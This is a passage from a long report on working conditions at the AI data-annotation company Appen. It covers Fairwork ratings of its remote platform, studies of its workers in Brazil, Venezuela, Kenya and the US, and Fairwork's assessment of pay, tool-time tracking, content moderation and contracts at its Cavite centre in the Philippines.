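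The representation point is harder to follow. In 2021 Fairwork awarded it to Appen because the policy guaranteed freedom of association and the right to elect representatives. At Fairwork's prompting, Appen also made clear that the policy applied to everyone on the platform. In 2022 only Clickworker and Jovoto, a design platform, got the point. Both had signed a German code of conduct that gives workers access to an ombuds office. Appen got it back in 2023 because of the same policy and a change to its terms that made it less risky for workers to bring claims.

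By 2025 six platforms had the representation point, up from two. Fairwork attributes the increase to its discussions with the companies, three of which had added statements recognising workers' right to organise. Such statements may protect workers who later try to form a union. But no platform in the cloudwork ratings has ever earned the further point for collective bargaining or governance, so there is little sign yet that workers have gained any say.

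Appen's record on due process also shows that a policy can differ greatly from what workers experience. Appen earned that point only in 2022, when Fairwork found that workers could contact the platform and that Appen explained its penalties. It lost the point in 2023, the same year it reported making appeals easier. Workers could now take a dispute to arbitration in the nearest available country, and Appen would pay up to $500 of the initial costs. That could help a worker with a large claim, but even free arbitration is probably too much trouble for someone who is owed $30.

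In September 2024 Alejandra earned $30 in a day, the most allowed by her account on a client's platform that she used through Appen. The next morning she found the account deactivated. The platform was probably Microsoft's UHRS, because she called the tasks "hitapps", a term used there. An automated email listed possible reasons, such as working from another country or producing poor work. She said she had done neither and that her quality scores were between 90% and 95%. After two months Appen told her it was investigating, and four months on she still had no explanation.

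Another Appen worker, in Brazil, told Fairwork that "the automated system is, many times, cruel", which is close to what Gray and Suri meant by "algorithmic cruelty". Two workers' reports are too few to show how often Appen closes accounts unfairly, but they are consistent with Fairwork's decision to withhold the due-process point, which requires an explanation for every penalty and an appeal that stays open to workers who have lost access.

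Written policies matter just as much to the scores of Appen's competitors. Workana earned its minimum-wage point in 2021 for a new rule against jobs that paid less than the minimum, before Fairwork knew how the company would enforce it. Two years later Workana scored zero. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelancing platform, rose from 1 point in 2023 to 8 in 2025 after making 14 changes, most of them to its terms of service. Fairwork said someone still needed to check whether the new rules worked. In the same report, an Elharefa worker complained that the platform had no effective way to settle disputes, although it had earned the due-process point. He may have been describing the time before the changes, but there is no way to tell from the score.

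### Appen and the other microwork platforms

| Platform | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appen | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clickworker | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remotasks | not rated | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microworkers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score on any platform | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

Appen has scored higher than the other four microwork platforms in every round since 2022. Those platforms scored low, and a single document can make the difference between 2 and 3 points. Still, on the evidence Fairwork found, Appen does more than Amazon to control the supply of workers and protect their safety.

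Appen scored 3 points in both 2023 and 2025, but its rank fell from fourth of 15 platforms to eighth of 16. In the meantime, several competitors had rewritten their policies, and Fairwork had added two translation companies that already scored well. Elharefa, the French freelancing site ComeUp and the Italian company Translated led in 2025 with 8 points each. Their workers mostly sell longer and more skilled jobs than tagging an image. Workers on ComeUp also choose what to offer and at what price, which makes it easier to build a minimum wage into the rules. But short tasks alone don't explain Appen's low score, since Prolific, which pays people small sums to take part in research, scored 5.

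### What Appen changed, and how much a rating can do

Appen has cooperated with Fairwork despite its low score. In 2023 it said that it capped the number of tasks a worker could take, so that more people would get some, and checked invoices for signs of overwork. In 2024 it joined a working group in which managers from seven platforms discuss how to meet Fairwork's standards. Appen had the lowest score of the seven in 2025, two points behind Prolific.

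For the 2025 report, it told Fairwork about two further changes. It was replacing separate tests for each project with general tests of varying difficulty, which should mean fewer unpaid tests. It was also setting up a scheme to give training materials and paid practice to people who had passed a test but couldn't find work. Both changes address kinds of unpaid time that microworkers reported in 2023. Fairwork described the changes as still under way, and its report has no figures on how many hours they saved or how many people got paid practice.

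These were two of the 56 changes that eight platforms made between the 2023 and 2025 reports. Fairwork estimates that the changes affect more than two million workers, counting everyone registered on the platforms. If it used Appen's own figure of a million contractors, most of them probably inactive, Appen would make up as much as half of the total.

Fairwork invited every platform to comment on its 2025 score. It published replies from ComeUp, Translated and Scale, but none from Appen. Scale objected that the evaluation of Remotasks was "overly subjective in key areas" and did not reflect all its improvements. Remotasks had made 11 changes and gained one point. Scale's complaint is partly fair, since a platform can meet most of the conditions for a threshold and still get no credit for them. But giving part of a point for each new policy would make the scores depend even more on paperwork.

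A more serious objection to voluntary ratings is that companies can ignore them. Mechanical Turk scored zero three times in a row, and Amazon's advertised business model stayed the same. Fairwork largely accepts this objection. It attributes the low scores to industry self-regulation and calls on governments to step in. It has also tried to give the ratings more weight through a pledge that universities, charities and businesses can sign, promising to favour better-rated platforms. Fairwork suggests a minimum score of 7, which would rule out Appen.

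In its first three reports, Fairwork also conceded that most of the changes it had won were "relatively minor", because they wrote existing practices into public policies. It argues that these changes still matter because workers can hold a company to a written promise. Workers can do this only if they know about the promise and someone at the company responds when they invoke it. In the 2025 survey, 40% of workers did not know they could appeal against a platform's decisions.

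Fairwork sees more promise in laws such as the European Union's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers cloudwork and gives even self-employed workers some rights over automated decisions. The directive applies to work done in the EU, so it would not help Alejandra in Peru find out why she lost her account.

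## Surveys and interviews with data annotators, from Latin America to the Philippines

Fairwork surveys at most a few dozen people on each platform. Other researchers have surveyed more people or interviewed them at greater length, but few of their studies are about Appen alone. The most detailed study of Appen alone, Fairwork's assessment of the Cavite site, covers the company's employees and not its remote crowd.

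### What microworkers told the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, surveyed 3,500 microworkers in 75 countries for *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018). The survey covered five platforms: Clickworker, Microworkers, Prolific, Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower. Appen bought CrowdFlower's successor in 2019.

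In 2017 these workers earned an average of $4.43 per paid hour, but $3.29 an hour when unpaid time was included, according to Bot Populi's *In Search of Flexibility*. Gizmodo gives the second figure as $3.31. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020) puts unpaid work at 20 minutes "every hour". This probably means 20 minutes on top of each paid hour, since $4.43 for 80 minutes comes to $3.32 an hour.

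About 70% of the workers on CrowdFlower, Clickworker and Microworkers earned less than the average, as did about 70% of Indian workers on Mechanical Turk. This may partly reflect where they lived, since hourly earnings averaged $4.70 in North America, $2.22 in Asia and the Pacific and $1.33 in Africa. About 88% of workers wanted more work, on average another 12 hours a week.

These figures describe CrowdFlower under its earlier owners. Fairwork's 2023 survey, whose sample included Appen, found a lower average of $2.15 an hour. The two surveys covered different mixes of platforms and countries, so the difference does not show that pay fell.

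### Brazilians on Appen and Lionbridge

Grohmann and Araújo (2021) studied Appen's remote workers more directly in *O chão de fábrica (brasileiro) da inteligência artificial* ("The (Brazilian) factory floor of artificial intelligence"). Between February and April 2020 they interviewed 16 Brazilians who worked on AI platforms, mainly Appen and its competitor Lionbridge. They gave questionnaires to 15 more and followed the workers' Facebook and WhatsApp groups. They found some participants through LinkedIn, where 776 Brazilians listed Appen as their employer, more than any other nationality except Americans.

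Many of the workers' complaints were about proving how long they had worked. Appen asked them to report their own hours and sometimes rejected the total. Daiana, a 25-year-old dentistry student, said she sometimes accepted the platforms' lower figure because she feared getting nothing otherwise. Tarcila, a law student, had to review 30 advertisements in a faulty app that sometimes showed only 15. Appen did not accept the screenshots she sent. Another worker couldn't open her rating tool for days and then received a warning for missing her quota.

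Appen paid through Payoneer, which charged $3 for each withdrawal, so Daiana let her earnings build up before taking them out. On a $30 withdrawal, the fee would have been 10%.

Workers also argued about how honest they needed to be with the platforms. Some used Google Translate to complete English tests and tasks, and Tarcila thought she could manage a project for German speakers without knowing German. Others complained that these workers did poor work. Clients who order judgements from fluent speakers may therefore sometimes receive them from people who aren't fluent.

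The study is good evidence that these problems occurred at Appen, but it can't show how common they were. People often join a workers' group because something has gone wrong, and many of the quotations do not identify the platform. *Beyond Mechanical Turk* (Grohmann and Fernandes Araújo, 2021), a chapter in English, covers the same two companies and probably draws on the same fieldwork, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

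*Microwork in Brazil* (Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2024) draws on interviews with 15 people who used several platforms, including Appen, and a survey of 477 Microworkers users. The interviews may be relevant to Appen, but the survey percentages are not about its workers, though readers could easily assume they are.

The one figure on how widespread a problem was among Appen's contractors concerns late payment. After the company moved to a new platform for managing workers, a third of payments to them were late, according to a Guardian report by Josh Taylor that OSnews quotes. Alejandra, the Peruvian worker who told Fairwork about her late payment, was evidently one of many.

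### Venezuelans, named and disguised

Venezuela became a major source of annotators when its economy collapsed and left many educated people without a living wage. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), which covers Venezuela, Argentina and Brazil, found that data work was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelan workers studied. This figure is for Venezuelan data workers in general, not Appen's specifically.

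Two of the main interview studies use pseudonyms for the platforms. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) calls its platforms Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub. Miceli and Posada interviewed 31 workers on these platforms and 10 at a BPO company in Argentina, and analysed 210 sets of task instructions. They found that people who badly needed the money learned to follow instructions without questioning them. Clickrating's workers checked the output of a search engine, which resembles Appen's business, but Lionbridge sold the same service, so the resemblance is not enough to justify citing the study as evidence about Appen.

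Posada (2024) uses the same three pseudonyms in *Deeply Embedded Wages*, for which he interviewed 36 or 38 workers (the paper gives both numbers). He traces their pay through digital wallets and local money changers, many of which take a fee. Being paid in dollars protected workers from hyperinflation but did not guarantee them the full amount. His book, *Platform Extractivism* (2026), also draws on research into three platforms in Venezuela.

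Journalists have been able to name Appen. Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported on Oskarina Fuentes Anaya in MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022). Fuentes joined Appen as a student in Venezuela, moved to Colombia in 2019 and began tagging data full time after she fell ill with diabetes. For a while she averaged $70 a week, about what she had made at a call centre. Then tasks became scarce, and in some weeks she earned $6 to $8, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal. A rare good task could bring in $300 in a few hours.

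Good tasks disappeared within seconds, so Fuentes stopped taking walks on weekdays and set an alarm to wake her when one appeared. Appen once suspended her account for "dishonest answers". Its customer service agreed that this was an administrative error, but she spent months pleading before she got the account back. Even so, she was grateful to Appen because, unlike other platforms, it had not stopped paying.

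Appen said it was trying to answer complaints faster. A spokesperson also said the company could punish Fuentes if the article named one of its clients. Such rules may explain why so few workers speak publicly.

Hao and Hernández's article includes much material on other companies. Its figure of a little more than 90 cents an hour for Venezuelans comes from Scale AI and applies to Remotasks. Fuentes also appears in three other accounts of Appen. She is the worker in Medina's *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms* (2023), which summarizes an El País article. She made an animated film, *Life of a Latin American Data Worker*, and she appears again, at 35, in *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, competing for tasks worth 5 to 25 cents. All four accounts tell her story, though a reader might take them for similar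 stories from several Appen workers.

### Newer evidence from Egypt, Kenya and the United States

More recent research mentions Appen without examining it separately. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), by the research group DiPLab, lists it among 11 major platforms that Egyptian data workers use. The list also includes UHRS, Remotasks and freelancing sites such as Upwork, so an average across all the workers would be a poor guide to any one platform.

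7 News' *Australia: Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations against AI company Appen* (2025) features Joan, Michael and Chychy, three labellers in Nairobi. Their accusations against Appen are serious enough to deserve an investigation, but a television report on three people can't establish how the company treats its Kenyan workforce.

The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Appen was among the 28, but there are no separate results for its workers. The survey took place a year after Appen lost its Google contract, by which time many of its American raters had presumably left.

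The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The organisers tested the questions on members of a union for Google's workers and recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people who were unhappy with their jobs. Still, the results suggest that unpaid waiting is not only a problem in poorer countries.

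### How Fairwork studied the Cavite site

Appen agreed in June 2024 to let Fairwork assess its centre in Cavite. The researchers visited in November, met managers and reviewed sample contracts and company policies. They interviewed 14 workers for about an hour each and received 129 valid survey responses, from about 9% of the 1,400 data workers. External reviewers scored the evidence independently before everyone discussed it. Fairwork settled on a final score of 4 out of 10 in October 2025, after Appen submitted further evidence.

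Management helped publicise the survey by emailing a flyer to all workers and posting it on bulletin boards. This let the researchers reach people they could not have found alone, but some workers may have wondered whether their managers would learn what they said. Fairwork tried to prevent this by contacting volunteers itself and refusing work email addresses, and it paid them for their time. People who had already lost their jobs were less likely to hear about the survey, which matters for questions about dismissal. As in its cloudwork surveys, Fairwork did not aim for a representative sample.

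The score of 4 is not comparable with the remote platform's 3. Fairwork assessed Cavite against its AI Principles, which have the same five headings as its cloudwork principles but different thresholds:

| Principle | Remote platform, 2025 | Points | Cavite, 2025 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Full payment on time | – | Minimum wage, paid in full and on time | 1 |
| Pay | Minimum wage | – | Living wage | – |
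| Conditions | Less precarity and overwork | 1 | Safe working conditions | – |
| Conditions | Health and safety | 1 | Paid leave and a safety net | – |
| Contracts | Clear terms | – | Decent contracts | – |
| Contracts | Contracts that match the work | – | Secure employment | – |
| Management | Due process | – | Fair treatment | 1 |
| Management | Equitable management | – | Data management, explanations and appeals | 1 |
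| Representation | Freedom of association | 1 | Freedom of association and a collective voice | 1 |
| Representation | Collective governance or bargaining | – | Democratic governance | – |

The minimum wage counts towards the first pay point in Cavite but the second on the remote platform, so a company could gain or lose a point by being scored under the other system. A better comparison for Cavite would be Sama, which has offices in Kenya and Uganda, or Humans in the Loop in Bulgaria, since Fairwork has assessed both against the AI Principles.

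### Pay in Cavite and the living-wage dispute

The gross monthly wage of ₱16,222.73, or about ₱743 a day, includes allowances for rice, laundry and clothing. Without them, basic pay is about ₱644 a day, 15% above the regional minimum of ₱560. Workers also receive the extra month's salary that Philippine law requires each year.

Fairwork compared this with a living wage of ₱1,146 a day, published by the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research organisation. Appen's managers objected that the figure was meant for a whole family and should not apply to each worker. IBON told Fairwork to apply it to individuals, because nobody could know how many people in each family had jobs.

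Appen's objection has some basis, since the title of IBON's table refers to a "family living wage". Two people in a household earning ₱743 each would together make more than ₱1,146. But a parent who is the only earner would fall about ₱400 a day short, whether or not Appen deserves the point. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they worried about covering their living costs most or all of the time, and only 5% said they never did.

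### Tool time and content moderation

On some projects, Appen measures "tool time", the time a worker spends actively submitting tasks. After two minutes without activity, the software starts counting idle time. Workers are supposed to get a paid half-hour break each day, but on certain projects they qualify for it only if they log eight hours of tool time. Someone who takes the break during an eight-hour shift can log at most seven and a half hours.

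Marites, a 34-year-old who tags thousands of images a day, said that she and her colleagues ask each other to click their mice during toilet breaks. Carlos, another annotator, said that workers had to make up time lost to power cuts. One in five survey respondents had been reprimanded for struggling to meet their targets. Fairwork also heard about headaches, blurry vision and back pain. Appen provides a nurse and a physiotherapist, who can treat these problems but cannot change the targets that help to cause them.

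Sick leave is also limited. Workers get five days of paid leave a year, but only after their first year. Some told Fairwork that they made up for sick days by working on their days off.

Content moderators also have to view violent or sexual material. One wrote that "the harm appears in dreams, normal conversation, [and] chores". In November 2024 Appen started a wellness programme that gives moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year, counselling and a tool that blurs images. Managers acknowledged that moderators sometimes have to remove the blur to judge an image correctly. Appen also gives moderators 20 sample tasks before they start and lets them ask for a transfer, though many workers felt they had little choice but to accept the project on offer.

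Support continues for only two weeks after a moderator leaves. UNI Global, an international federation of unions, recommends at least two years. Fairwork credited Appen with these improvements but still withheld the point for safe conditions, citing the high strain of the work.

### Contracts that last as long as the client's order

Appen employs its Cavite annotators on project contracts, which have no fixed end date but end when certain conditions are met, such as the client withdrawing the work. Appen puts everyone on mandatory time off (MTO) when a project finishes, but only part of the team when the volume of work drops. Workers on MTO lose their pay and benefits. Workers told Fairwork they did not know how managers chose who would go on MTO or who would get a transfer.

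Managers said that MTO usually lasts no more than a week, while Marites said that she had gone months without pay. Both may be right, but Fairwork gives no figures on how often MTO occurs or how long it lasts. Even five unpaid days, at ₱743 a day, would reduce a month's wage to about ₱12,500.

MTO lets Appen stop paying people without dismissing them. Appen's managers described it as giving workers flexibility when demand varies, but it seems to give most of the flexibility to Appen. Nearly half of the survey respondents had worked there for three years or more. Under Fairwork's principles, that should entitle them to the option of a permanent contract, which Appen did not offer.

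### The management points and the 15 changes

Fairwork gave Appen both points for management. It cited policies against harassment and abuse of authority, which workers generally considered effective, and several interviewees called their managers supportive. Appen also showed that workers could appeal a dismissal within five working days and challenge the quality checks that affect their performance scores.

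Carlos, however, told Fairwork, "I've seen people let go after they complained," and added that workers on some projects were afraid to speak up. To earn the first management point, a company must ensure that raising concerns does not put workers at a disadvantage. One man's account does not prove that Appen dismissed anyone for complaining, and conditions may vary between projects. But Fairwork does not address his account in its published reasons for the point, and a right of appeal is of limited use to workers who are afraid to complain.

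Appen made 15 changes during the assessment, which helped it earn points. It removed a privacy notice clause that allowed it to collect data on union membership. In March 2025 it stopped using Time Doctor, a program that could monitor workers' screens. Fairwork still describes the measurement of tool time as a current practice, so dropping Time Doctor may not have ended it.

Appen earned its point for representation largely through another change, an Engagement Forum where workers can raise concerns. The forum meets monthly during paid hours and its members elect their leaders, but managers can still decide what to do about complaints. Appen also tells new employees that it "adheres to workers' right to organise and bargain" under Philippine law. This is weaker than Fairwork's threshold, which requires a willingness to recognise and bargain with a union.

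The survey could not test most of these changes because it closed in early February 2025, before Appen dropped Time Doctor, issued new guidance on obtaining moderators' consent or began regular mental health check-ins. The forum had started in November, the same month as the survey, so respondents had little experience of it. None of the 15 changes raised basic pay, ended MTO or gave annotators permanent contracts. Appen's managers told Fairwork that permanent contracts and paid leave for people in their first year were key goals for the near future.
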